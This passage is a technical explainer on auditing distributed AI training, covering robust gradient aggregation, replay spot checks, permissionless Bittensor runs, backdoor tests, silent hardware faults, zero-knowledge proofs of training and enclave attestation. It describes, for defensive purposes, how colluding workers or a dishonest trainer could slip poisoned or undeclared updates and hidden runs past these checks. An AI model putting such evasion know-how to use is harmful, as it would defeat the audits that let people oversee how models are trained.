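A plain average puts no limit on the damage one worker can do. If worker 5 sent −400 instead of 0.4 for the weight in the test case, the average would fall from 0.40 to −49.65. Robust aggregation combines the gradients by a rule that limits such damage. Four rules are well known:

- The coordinate median sorts the workers' values at each weight and takes the middle one. With eight workers, it takes the mean of the two middle values.
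- The trimmed mean drops the k highest and k lowest values at each weight and averages the rest.
- Krum selects one worker's whole gradient. It allows for f bad workers among N and scores each gradient by adding up the squared distances to its N − f − 2 nearest neighbours. The gradient with the lowest score becomes the update.
- Centred clipping starts from a guess and measures each gradient's difference from it. It shortens every difference that exceeds a fixed limit, moves the guess by the average of the results, and repeats this until the guess stops moving.

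In the test case, with k and f both set to 1, Krum scores each value by the sum of its squared distances to its five nearest neighbours. For worker 3's 0.4, four of these neighbours are 0.1 away and one is 0.2 away, so the score is 4 × 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.08, the lowest of the eight. Worker 5's −0.4 scores 2.79. Centred clipping with a limit of 0.2 might start from the plain average, 0.30. Worker 5's difference from the average is clipped from −0.7 to −0.2 and worker 6's from 0.3 to 0.2, which moves the estimate to 0.35. The next round gives 0.3625, and the estimate settles at about 0.367.

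| Rule | Worker 5 sends 0.4 (correct) | Sends −0.4 | Sends −400 | Sends 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.40 | 0.30 | −49.65 | 0.375 |
| Coordinate median | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.40 | 0.367 | 0.367 | 0.367 |
| Krum | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Centred clipping | 0.40 | 0.367 | 0.367 | 0.371 |

All four rules handle the −400 well. In the last column, worker 5 sends 0.2, the same value that worker 4 sends honestly, and all four rules give results further from 0.40 than the plain average does. Krum also selects a different worker's value.

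The rules also need enough honest workers. The median fails once half the workers collude, because they then control the middle value. The trimmed mean tolerates only as many bad workers as the number of values it drops from each end. Krum with f = 4 among eight workers would count only two neighbours, so four colluders who sent identical gradients would all get the best possible score, zero. For centred clipping, *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) assumes that fewer than half of the workers are bad.

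All four also rely on honest gradients resembling each other, which is harder to guarantee. If only worker 6 had medical records, its gradient might differ from the other seven at many weights, and a robust rule would then suppress the data that the group wanted from it. Gorbunov and colleagues therefore assume that all workers draw their batches from the same data. They cite a proof that, without this assumption, no method can guarantee an arbitrarily accurate result.

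Even with shared data, attackers can exploit the normal spread between batches. *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (2025) cites a finding that most leading robust rules limit the error only to the largest deviation among the honest workers. ("Byzantine" workers are those that may send anything.) In the test case, the seven honest values average 0.40 and the furthest are 0.2 away, so a limit of that size would allow any result from 0.2 to 0.6. In the "A Little Is Enough" attack, colluding workers stay within the normal spread but all shift their values in the same direction. Gorbunov and colleagues cite evidence that this works against Krum and the trimmed mean.

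### Adding spot checks

Small pushes do the most harm when an attacker can repeat them for thousands of steps. Gorbunov and colleagues therefore combine centred clipping, which limits the damage at each step, with random replays that get repeat offenders banned. Their protocol has no trusted server, and a step goes like this:

1. A public random seed determines each worker's batch. The worker computes its gradient, cuts it into slices and publishes a hash of each slice.
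2. Each slice goes to the worker that owns it. The owner combines the slices by centred clipping and publishes a hash of the result.
3. The workers jointly draw a random number that none of them can predict or control. They use it to check the owners' results with inner products, which must add up to zero because the clipped differences cancel out.
4. The same number selects a few validators and a target for each. A validator recomputes its target's gradient instead of computing one of its own for the next step.
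5. If a validator reports a mismatch, everyone recomputes the disputed gradient. The group bans the target if the report was right and the validator if it was false.

A worker can also remove another that breaks the protocol, for example by refusing to send data, but the worker that removes it must leave too. This stops a dishonest minority from expelling the honest majority. If 7 of 16 workers are dishonest and one of them removes an honest worker, 6 of the remaining 14 are dishonest, a slightly smaller share than before.

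Gorbunov and colleagues tested the protocol on an image classifier with 16 workers, 7 of them malicious. The attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step, for example by reversing their gradients and multiplying them by 1,000. The group usually banned all seven within 150 steps. With strong clipping and two validators per step, which took an eighth of the computing, the model regained its accuracy after every type of attack. One validator was enough against every attack except the one called "A Little Is Enough". The coordinate median, one of the methods they compared, failed to train the model even without an attack.

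The protocol is much less effective against a worker that cheats only once. With two validators among 16 workers, each worker has a one in eight chance of being checked at each step. If 7 of the 16 are bad and never report each other, a bad worker's chance of being caught falls to about 7.5% per step, so a single false gradient goes undetected more than nine times out of ten. The validators also need access to the training data, which rules out private batches. Because they compare hashes, all the workers' hardware must produce bit-identical results.

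*SENTINEL* (2026) points out that the usual guarantees for robust aggregation cover gradients from parallel copies of a model, but not the values passed between stages when a model is split into a pipeline. One earlier system caught all the attacks by assigning a duplicate to every worker, but this halved the speed of training.

### When a contribution covers many steps

Workers in different cities rarely have links fast enough to exchange gradients at every step. DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) lets each worker train its own copy for H steps before it sends anything. Its contribution is then the change in its weights:

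Δ_r = θ_start − θ_r

where θ_start is the shared weights at the start of the round and θ_r is worker r's weights after H local steps. If a weight starts at 0.500 and ends at 0.470 on worker r, the contribution is 0.030. The workers average these changes, often called pseudo-gradients, and a second optimizer applies the result to the shared model. Communication falls by a factor of about H, though *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes a loss of aggregation quality as the number of workers grows.

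Synchronising less often leaves an auditor with fewer records. If the imaginary trillion-parameter run synchronised every 100 steps, its contributions would shrink from 200 EB to 2 EB, and their hashes from 3.2 GB to 32 MB. Replaying one contribution would take 100 local steps instead of one, but the auditor would need only that worker's batches, not the other workers' gradients.

Longer contributions need a wider tolerance if the replay runs on different hardware. They also make screening less sensitive, because one undeclared batch is only a hundredth of worker 5's data for the round. The record must also include each worker's optimizer values, since these differ between workers.

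*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, describes a method in which groups of chips, called learners, train at their own speed and send parts of their weights to a central synchroniser. The synchroniser waits only for a minimum number of learners, so a broken machine doesn't stop the others. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, splitting the chips into eight learners kept 80% of their time productive, compared with 40% for one large group.

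An auditor of such a run can't insist on a contribution from every learner, because some are legitimately absent. The record has to list which learners took part in each merge and how much weight each received. The synchroniser calculates the weight from figures that the learners report:

weight = tokens × (tokens / steps)

The system protects against hardware failures but not against deliberately false reports from learners. A learner that doubled its reported token count would get four times its proper weight, so one of eight otherwise equal learners could raise its share of the total weight from 12.5% to 36%.

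### Runs that anyone can join

Two recent language-model runs let strangers contribute without approval. Both used Gauntlet, a scoring system that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe. Gauntlet runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own currency. Its central test asks whether a contribution improves the model:

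score = L(θ; D) − L(θ − βΔ; D)

where L is the loss, D a random sample of training data, Δ the contribution and β a small step size. If the loss falls from 2.600 to 2.598, the worker scores 0.002. These scores vary widely from round to round, so the validator ranks the workers it has tested in a round and updates a long-term rating, rather as chess players gain and lose rating points.

A worker could score well by copying someone else's contribution. To discourage this, each worker has to train on data assigned to it, and the validator checks whether the contribution lowers the loss more on that data than on a random sample. The validator averages the results over time, and the average should be positive for workers that used their assigned data and near zero for those that didn't. It also runs checks that take less compute, looking for late or malformed submissions and inspecting a few weights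 from each worker's copy of the model to see whether that copy has fallen behind.

In the first Gauntlet run, validators could score five workers per round, and the 15 with the best overall scores supplied the update. The run produced a model with 1.2 billion weights after 20,000 rounds. Gauntlet let workers change their settings and use extra data, and rewarded them if this helped, so Lidin and colleagues could only estimate that the model had seen between 100 and 200 billion tokens. An auditor can't tell from these scores what data went into the model.

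Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used the same system for a much larger model. Each worker had at least eight B200 GPUs and trained for 30 local steps per round. The table compares the run with two others that admitted only approved participants:

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Who could join | Workers | Local steps per contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Gauntlet run | 1.2 billion | 100–200 billion | anyone | best 15 each round | 1 |
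| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | approved workers | up to 14 | 100 |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | approved workers | not stated | 1 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | anyone | 16.9 per round on average, at least 70 in all | 30 |

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, an older model that Meta trained on nearly twice as many tokens. Covenant-72B's developers call its training run the largest collaborative run of its kind. 0G Labs (2026), a competitor, disputes this in a press release, claiming that it trained a model with 107 billion weights eight months earlier.

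On average, 24.4 workers submitted a contribution in each round, and the update included 16.9 of these contributions. The run accepted at most 20 contributions per round and deliberately kept spare workers available, so the difference doesn't measure cheating. Lidin and colleagues had admitted in their earlier paper that Gauntlet might never detect some malicious workers, and that a single bad update could get through before a worker's rating fell. To limit the second risk, both runs rescaled contributions so that none could dominate by size.

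Covenant-72B also shows that a trainer can keep every contribution. Workers selected only 64 of every 4,096 values, shortened each to two bits, and uploaded the result to cloud storage that all participants could read. With 12 bits to mark each value's position, a contribution takes up about 2 GB. At an average of 16.9 contributions per round over roughly 5,500 rounds, all of them would take up about 180 TB. To replay a contribution, an auditor would also need the values that the worker had held back in earlier rounds, because the software adds these to the next contribution before compressing it.

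Participants also have to trust whoever runs the validators. In the first run, the validator with the most money at stake supplied the list of accepted workers. Covenant AI, the company behind the larger run, has since left Bittensor and accused one of its founders of exercising far more control than the network's public image suggests. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* notes that nobody has independently confirmed the accusation.

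*PoGO* (Orlicki, 2025) proposes a similar loss test for a blockchain. Orlicki estimates that testing an update on 1% of the data in 4-bit arithmetic would take 0.0125 GPU-hours if the full-precision forward pass takes 10 GPU-hours. Neither figure was measured in a training run.

A validator can also test for a specific harm, such as a backdoor, but the test may become less effective during the run. In an experiment in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), the attacker's average score on such a test peaked at 93.3% in round 3 and fell to 46.7% by round 24, while honest workers stayed below about 10%. The score probably fell because the attacker's model had memorised its trigger, so the examples in the test affected it less. By round 18, some workers scored the attacker below the rejection threshold. The system therefore takes a majority vote and adds a second test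 that gets stronger over time.

### Faulty hardware

A wrong gradient can come from an honest worker with a faulty chip. In silent data corruption, hardware returns a wrong result without reporting an error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) puts the total number of unexpected interruptions in Meta's run at 419, so silent corruption caused about 1.4% of them. The true number of faults is probably higher, since these figures exclude faults that nobody noticed.

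Real faults often produce errors that look harmless. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) compared training on healthy machines with training on machines that a cloud provider had removed from service. The gradient errors were mostly small, but the models could still end up with different weights, and some runs had sudden jumps in the loss.

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) deliberately caused faults by flipping bits during matrix multiplications on one GPU. Only the bits that set a number's rough size measurably affected the loss, and faults in the backward pass did the most harm. They raised the length of the gradient, normally about 2, to as much as 10¹⁹ and sometimes to infinity. Training software usually shortens long gradients by multiplying them by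 a limit divided by their length. If the length is infinite, this factor is zero, so one faulty worker could cancel the work of all the others for that step.

The detector built by Altenbernd and colleagues recomputes a training step when the size of the weight updates changes suddenly and the gradient's length jumps. For a model with 1.3 billion weights, faults raised the final loss from 3.26 to 3.34, and recomputing the flagged steps brought it back to 3.26. The detector slowed training by about 1%. Each worker could in principle run it before the gradients are summed, which would locate the faulty device, but the researchers tested only one GPU. They caution that similar spikes occur in normal training.

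Comparing the workers' copies of the model after each step would miss these faults. Averaging introduces the same error from the faulty gradient into all eight copies, so they still match.

A more direct method compares the workers during the computation. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the values inside the model grow as they pass through each layer, and compares each worker with the median of the others. All the workers have the same weights, so a large difference suggests a fault. Errors in attention's queries, or in the keys it compares them with, barely affect this measurement but do the most lasting damage, so TrainSDC computes those vectors twice. The whole system slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%.

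Hardware faults also complicate replay audits, because a healthy machine won't reproduce them. If six steps of an honest run contain a fault, an auditor who replays a random 1% of the steps has about a 6% chance of finding at least one. An automatic penalty for a single mismatch would therefore punish some honest trainers. A dishonest trainer could also blame a faulty chip for a mismatch caused by an undeclared batch, though the excuse would fail if recomputing the gradient from that batch gave exactly the same result.

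### What screening misses

In the single-weight example, worker 5's −0.4 is easy to spot because the other seven values are close together. A real gradient has billions of values, and honest workers' gradients differ at all of them. If the workers draw their batches from the same data, each worker will have the lowest of the eight values at about an eighth of the weights. The same is true if worker 5 uses an undeclared batch of ordinary text, so its gradient would not stand out. That gradient would also lower the loss about as much as one from the declared batch, so Gauntlet would give it a similar score. Worker 5 might do poorly on the test on assigned data, but one poor result barely changes an average over many rounds.

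Stricter thresholds would catch more bad contributions, but they would also exclude more honest workers with unusual data. A batch in a rare language and a poisoned batch can both produce an outlying gradient, and screening doesn't show why a gradient is unusual. Replaying the declared batch would clear the worker with the rare-language batch and expose the one with the poisoned batch if it had lied about its data.

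Checks on the training process can detect some attacks without a full replay. *PoTS* (2025) tests each update statistically against the previous checkpoint. In most of the language models studied, it could detect a backdoor attack once about 10% of the examples in a batch were poisoned, which was also the level at which the attack became effective. The test is useful against known attacks, but it doesn't establish that the rest of the batch was the data the worker declared.

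Screening mainly protects the model. For eight organisations that fear sabotage, clipping and loss tests are well worth their modest overhead, and occasional replays can deal with repeat offenders. A regulator auditing a single company gains much less. If that company secretly trains on the test questions, its gradients are well formed and improve the model by the measure the company cares about, so screening does not reject them.

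## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Replaying a training step would expose a company that secretly trains on test questions, but the auditor needs the weights and the batch, which the company may refuse to share. A zero-knowledge proof would let the auditor check a gradient without seeing either.

For a single contribution, worker 5 would publish commitments to the weights θ, its batch B and its gradient g. It would then prove that the values inside the commitments satisfy

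g = ∇L(θ; B)

If the declared batch gives 0.4, worker 5 has practically no chance of producing a valid proof for −0.4. The auditor learns nothing about the three values except that the equation holds.

### Turning a gradient into whole numbers

The usual proof systems work with whole numbers modulo a prime, so the trainer first converts everything to fixed point, as it would for additive commitments. Negative numbers are represented by positive ones, so −40 becomes 57 modulo 97. The numbers must again stay small enough not to wrap around. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover for the outputs of trained language models that uses a prime just under 2³¹. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can already reach 2²⁹, so the system has to enforce bounds on its intermediate values.

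### Sumcheck on four products

Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, where each entry of the result is a sum of products. The gradient for one weight in a simple layer is such a sum. The worker multiplies the weight's input by the error passed back from the layer above for each example, then adds the products across the batch.

Suppose the batch has four examples, with inputs (1, 2, 3, 5) and errors (2, 1, 4, 3). The worker claims that the gradient is 2 + 2 + 12 + 15 = 31. The auditor has only commitments to the two lists. The sumcheck protocol reduces the claim about the sum of four products to a claim about a single product.

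The worker cuts each list in half and draws a straight line from each number in the first half to its counterpart in the second. The inputs become 1 + 2X and 2 + 3X, and the errors become 2 + 2X and 1 + 2X. Setting X to 0 gives the first halves and setting it to 1 gives the second halves. The worker multiplies the matching lines and sends the auditor the total:

g₁(X) = (1 + 2X)(2 + 2X) + (2 + 3X)(1 + 2X) = 4 + 13X + 10X²

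The auditor checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 4 + 27 = 31 and picks a random number, say 2. At X = 2 the inputs are (5, 8) and the errors are (6, 5), so the lists are half as long, and their products should add up to g₁(2) = 70. The second round works the same way:

g₂(X) = (5 + 3X)(6 − X) = 30 + 13X − 3X²

If the auditor now picks 3, the lists shrink to the single numbers 14 and 3. The right-hand column shows what happens if the worker claims a gradient of 35 instead:

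| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed gradient | 31 | 35 |
| First polynomial | 4 + 13X + 10X² | 6 + 13X + 10X² |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 4 + 27 = 31 | 6 + 29 = 35 |
| Its value at 2 | 70 | 72 |
| Second polynomial | 30 + 13X − 3X² | 31 + 13X − 3X² |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 30 + 40 = 70 | 31 + 41 = 72 |
| Its value at 3 | 42 | 43 |
| Product of the last two numbers | 14 × 3 = 42 | 14 × 3 = 42 |

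The false claim passes both intermediate checks and fails the last one. The worker escapes detection only if a false polynomial agrees with the true one at the auditor's random number. Two different quadratics agree at two points at most, so modulo 97 the chance is at most 2/97 per round, or about 4% over both rounds. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a prime near 2²⁵⁵, which brings the chance below 2⁻²⁴⁸ for each of its sumchecks.

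The auditor can check the 14 and the 3 without seeing the lists. Each is a weighted sum of the original entries, with weights that depend only on the auditor's random numbers. For example, 14 = 2×1 − 3×2 − 4×3 + 6×5. With additive commitments, the auditor can form the same weighted sum of the committed values. A zero-knowledge version also masks the polynomials and keeps the 14 and the 3 secret.

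Each round halves the lists, so checking a million products takes 20 rounds. To check a matrix product, the auditor first combines the rows and columns with random weights, then runs one sumcheck that covers every entry.

### Lookup tables and recursion

Sumcheck doesn't directly handle functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For these, the worker proves that every pair of input and output it used appears in a public table. Suppose the table holds (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the worker used (2, 2), (−1, 0) and (2, 2) again. A random number from the auditor, say 10, turns each pair into one number, the input plus ten times the output. The worker's pairs become 22, −1 and 22. It then shows that, for another random number β,

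1/(β + 22) + 1/(β − 1) + 1/(β + 22) = 2/(β + 22) + 1/(β − 1)

The left side has one term for each use of the table, and the right side has one term for each entry used, multiplied by the number of times it is used. If the worker had claimed that ReLU turns −1 into 1, the left side would contain 1/(β + 9), which no table entry can match. Both sides are sums, so sumcheck can verify them. The backward pass needs the slope of ReLU, which is 0 or 1 and can be looked up in another table.

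Some functions would need enormous tables, including softmax, which uses exponentials to turn attention scores into proportions. Liang and colleagues split each exponent into digits, so that e⁻²³ becomes e⁻²⁰ × e⁻³, and look up each factor in a small table. Even so, softmax took 56% to 64% of the proving time for their models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights.

The proof joins these pieces by working backwards from the last operation. Each sumcheck ends with a claim about the operation's inputs. Those inputs are the outputs of an earlier operation, so the process repeats until only claims about committed values remain.

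Recursion combines the proofs of individual training steps. Checking a proof is a computation, so the trainer can prove that it checked the proofs for steps 1 and 2 and that step 2 started from the weights step 1 produced. Repeating this gives one short proof for the whole run. The auditor has much less to check, but the trainer still has to prove every step.

### Proofs of training steps

The table compares systems that prove training itself. Most of the figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Liang and colleagues, who reran zkPoT on their own hardware and took the others from the original papers. The figures for zkDL and VeriLoRA come from *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026). *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) presents the Verifiable Fine-Tuning system. A dash marks a figure missing from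 these comparisons.

| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT (2023, history) | logistic regression, 1,000 weights | 600 s in all | 350 MB | 30 s |
| zkDL (2023, history) | image networks, tens of millions of weights | – | – | – |
| Kaizen (2024, history) | VGG-11, an image classifier, 10.1 million weights | 882 s per step | 1.63 MB | 0.13 s |
| ZKAudit (2024, history) | MobileNet v2, an image classifier, 3.5 million weights | 328 s per step | 9 KB | 0.006 s |
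| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (2025) | language model, LoRA | 16.8–31.2 s per step | 4–6 MB for the whole run | under 0.2 s |
| VeriLoRA (2026) | OPT-13B, a language model, LoRA | about 250 s per step | – | – |

The times for zkPoT and Kaizen leave out the commitments, which took another 3,690 and 218 seconds respectively. At Kaizen's speed, proving a run with as many steps as OPEN-1B, but on a model 160 times smaller, would take more than two years.

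The newer systems look much faster, partly because the proof can skip the gradients of weights that LoRA leaves unchanged. At 16.8 seconds per step, a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take less than five hours to prove, which seems practical for a company that fine-tunes models for clients. Akgül and colleagues report that their fixed-point approximations raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2% to 3%. Their timings are for 2,048 tokens, whereas one step of OPEN-1B processed about 4.7 million tokens and computed a gradient for every weight.

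### Proofs of process and proofs of outcome

*zkLLMPoT* proves how a finished model scores, despite the phrase "proof of training for large language models" in its full title. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as the loss on some text, and an acceptable range. The trainer then commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the test sequences, so the trainer can't tune the model to them. Finally, the trainer proves the score. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the backward pass and the optimizer.

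The computation needed for the proof therefore doesn't depend on how long the training took. For a model with 13 billion weights and a 512-token test, Liang and colleagues give a proving time of 131 seconds. They got this figure by adding up benchmarks of separate operations on synthetic data, some of them interpolated, rather than by timing a complete proof. They also compare their results with Kaizen's 882 seconds per step, but this comparison favors *zkLLMPoT* because Kaizen proves a gradient update, while *zkLLMPoT* proves one forward evaluation.

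A proof of outcome may be enough for an auditor to check a claimed capability, and an unusually low loss on a passage suggests that the model has memorised it. But very different training runs can produce the same score. In the test case, worker 5's batch leaves the weight at 0.470 instead of 0.460, and a model with that change could easily stay within the acceptable range. The auditor would also miss a backdoor unless one of the test sequences contained its trigger.

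### What proofs of inference cost now

Proofs of inference cover only the forward pass, so their overhead gives a rough idea of the minimum overhead that a full proof of training might have. The best current reference point is FlashProve, a research prototype that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2026. It proves that a committed model produced a given reply, without revealing the weights.

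Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are used for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, one H100 GPU proves about 110 tokens per second. A proof for 1,024 tokens is about 19 MB, and checking it takes 21 seconds on a single processor thread. FlashProve needed about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary inference across the test runs and 94 times at the heaviest load. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports a range of 70 to 95 times and adds that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model.

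If a training prover reached the same ratio, proving every step of a $100 million run would cost $7 billion to $9.5 billion. Proving a random 1% of the steps would cost nearly as much as the run. The ratio may not hold for the backward pass and the optimizer, but it is high enough that complete proofs of frontier runs are unlikely soon.

FlashProve also proves a fixed integer version of the model. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that the floating-point model a company serves will sometimes give a different answer, and then even an honest company can't produce a proof. Solberg avoids the mismatch by serving the integer version. That raised the perplexity of one 32-billion-weight model by 8.3%, and proving without zero knowledge took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens.

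Song's own proposal keeps the floating-point model and proves that random blocks of the computation are correct to within a rounding tolerance. But its default settings would let a provider skip just under half of the computation and still pass. A training version with the same threshold would accept a step in which worker 5 had replaced an eighth of the data.

### The 36-month proposal

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that zero-knowledge proofs could cover frontier training if they check the floating-point arithmetic directly and only in random places. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months and add roughly 2% to 10% to the cost of training.

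In one design, the trainer commits in advance to the starting weights, the dataset and a description of the training procedure. At every step, the GPUs hash six arrays of values per layer, and a device installed by the auditor hashes the traffic between machines. The auditor later chooses a step and some entries in the arrays. The trainer repeats the computation on its GPUs and gives the intermediate values to a proving program, which checks that they match the hashes and that each chosen entry follows from its inputs.

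Ordinary sumcheck doesn't work here because regrouping a floating-point sum changes its rounding, so the program recomputes random entries of each matrix, adding the terms in their original order. If it checks 4,605 entries, the probability of missing an error that affects 1% of the matrix is about 10⁻²⁰. If only one entry in 100,000 is wrong, the probability of catching it is about 4.5%.

The evidence is strongest for deterministic arithmetic, the largest part of the overhead. It slowed training of a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s by 1.6% with sequences of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% with sequences of 8,192. The estimate that hashing adds 0.5% to 1.5% assumes a faster program than the one tested, which added 1.6% to 3.3%. The estimate of proving overhead is based on assumed speeds.

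Those costs also depend on proving very little of the run. For Llama 3.1 405B, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one full step would occupy 1,024 GPUs for seven hours and cost about $14,000. Their example budget of $326,000 covers ten such proofs in a run of 100,000 steps, plus 10,600 smaller checks, most of which cover a single operation. Proving every step would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times their assumed training budget of $100 million, even though each proof samples its matrices. If worker 5 cheats at one step, there is a one in 10,000 chance that the ten full proofs include that step.

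The proposal lists thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a full language model in floating point. They set a first target of one million weights and say that failure would force a redesign. The auditor's network device also needs a reliable way to match traffic to gradients, which is difficult when a ring carries partial sums in a format that can change with NCCL's settings.

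Faulty chips would make honest proofs fail, just as they make honest replays fail. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 silent errors in a run of this size.

The design leaves out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning, training across several data centres and traffic between GPUs in the same machine, so it excludes much of current frontier practice. The low overhead is plausible for the parts the team measured, but 36 months looks like a target for a research programme that has yet to show that its central proof works.

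### What a proof would settle for worker 5

If every contribution needed a proof, worker 5 could not claim that its −0.4 came from the declared batch. But it could still commit to the undeclared batch and produce a valid proof of that batch's gradient. The auditor also has to require a Merkle proof that the batch is at the right position in a dataset the trainer committed to before the run. The other seven organisations could then verify that worker 5 had used the declared data without seeing any of it, whereas they would need access to the data to replay the batch themselves.

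A proof can be valid even if the training data were unacceptable. A company could commit to a dataset that contains the test questions, and every proof would pass. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest proving facts about the dataset's contents as well, for example that a public classifier flags less than a certain share of the data.

A proof of one contribution can't show what else was added to the gradient sum. To show that, the trainer would have to prove every sum and every optimizer update, in an unbroken chain from the starting weights to the released model. An undeclared gradient or an extra update between two steps would then break the chain. If the trainer proves only randomly selected steps, either could go unnoticed in the steps left unproved.

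Even an unbroken chain covers only one model. That model's starting weights could come from an earlier, undeclared run, unless the company derives them from a public random seed. The company could also train a second model on other chips and never publish a commitment for it.

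## Trusted hardware and the problem of unrecorded work

A training record is complete if it includes every update that shaped the model. Applying only the recorded updates, in order, to the declared initial weights must produce the released weights. The initial weights must be random or have a complete record of their own. Replays and proofs test whether an existing entry is true, so they cannot test an update that was never recorded.

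### What a flawless record can leave out

Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 chips and records every step correctly. It also trains a second model on test questions, using 200 chips in another building, and does not record that run. An honest company that did only the first run would have the same record, so any check that uses only the record and passes the honest company would also pass the dishonest one.

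A hidden training run can influence the recorded model without adding an update to it. A company could have the hidden model write training data, or use it to find out which of eight data mixtures works best, a result that takes only three bits to communicate. A regulator may therefore want a record of every run on every chip, which is much more than a complete record of one model's training.

Extra steps between two checkpoints are easier to deal with. Suppose the record holds hashes of the state after step 400 and the state at the start of step 401, but no rule requires them to match. If the company takes 50 undeclared steps in between, replays of steps 400 and 401 both pass, because each starts from the state recorded for it.

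The auditor can prevent this by requiring each stretch to begin with exactly the weights and optimizer values that ended the previous one. AFTUNE, the system in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, enforces this continuity between its blocks. To hide extra steps, the company would then have to claim that step 400 itself produced the altered state, and replaying step 400 would show that it didn't. The weights at the end of the last stretch must also match the released model, or the company could add its extra steps there.

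Linking does nothing about the run in the other building. For that, the auditor needs evidence that doesn't come from the trainer's record.

### How attestation works

An enclave keeps its program and data separate from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Attestation lets an outsider check which program is running there:

1. The chip maker gives each chip a private key that ordinary software can't read, and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
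2. When the enclave starts, the processor hashes the program it loads. This hash is the measurement.
3. The auditor sends a fresh random number. The processor signs the measurement, the random number and any data the program wants to certify, such as the latest link of the hash chain.
4. The auditor checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the measurement with the hash of a program it has inspected. The random number shows that the statement is new.

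If worker 5 changed one instruction in the program, the measurement would no longer match. But this protects against the undeclared batch only if the program also checks that the batch comes from the right position in the committed dataset. A zero-knowledge proof has the same requirement.

Attestation covers one program on one chip, and the trainer can run anything on other chips. The trainer could also restart the enclave from an old saved state, train several versions and submit only the one it prefers. Preventing such restarts requires a counter or protected storage that the trainer can't reset.

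Researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken enclaves. That is a serious limitation here, because a trainer normally has physical access to its own machines.

### Enclaves on many GPUs

Large-scale training inside enclaves requires GPUs that protect their own memory and encrypt what they send. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) describes NVIDIA's design, in which each pair of communicating devices shares a key and the connections between them are considered untrusted, even inside one server. The paper suggests changing the size of PyTorch's gradient buckets to reduce the delay that encryption adds to gradient exchange.

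The overhead depends heavily on the hardware and the task. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested inference on one H100 that repeatedly swapped models in and out of memory. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher without protection, mainly because the protected GPU had to encrypt and decrypt each model as it loaded. A training run rarely reloads its model, so these figures are a poor guide to training overhead.

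*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) is more relevant because it measures traffic between GPUs. On four B200s, encryption reduced the bandwidth of direct transfers by 11% to 18%. NCCL's all-reduce fell from 185 to 156 GB per second, which the paper reports as a 10% loss, but its figures imply about 16%. An all-reduce therefore takes 19% longer, which adds about 2% to a training step if all-reduce normally takes a tenth of that step. Small writes took about four times as long, which is a bigger problem for expert parallelism.

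Those four GPUs were in one machine. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya expects that encrypting traffic between machines with low overhead will require NVIDIA's Rubin generation or later. He also notes that accelerators from Google, Amazon and AMD don't encrypt the links between chips, and that most frontier computing still runs on unencrypted internal networks.

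### Checking ordinary GPUs from an enclave

Companies will keep older GPUs for years, so Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, combine an ordinary GPU with an enclave on a server's main processor. They want to certify differential privacy, a guarantee that no single person's data has much influence on the model. The trainer provides this guarantee by limiting each example's gradient to a maximum length C and adding random noise to the batch's total. The noise makes the model worse, so a company has a reason to leave it out and claim the guarantee anyway.

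The enclave keeps the official copy of the weights and optimizer values. Each step works as follows:

1. The GPU computes the gradients, shortens them and sends their average to the enclave.
2. The enclave rejects an average longer than C, apart from a tiny allowance for rounding.
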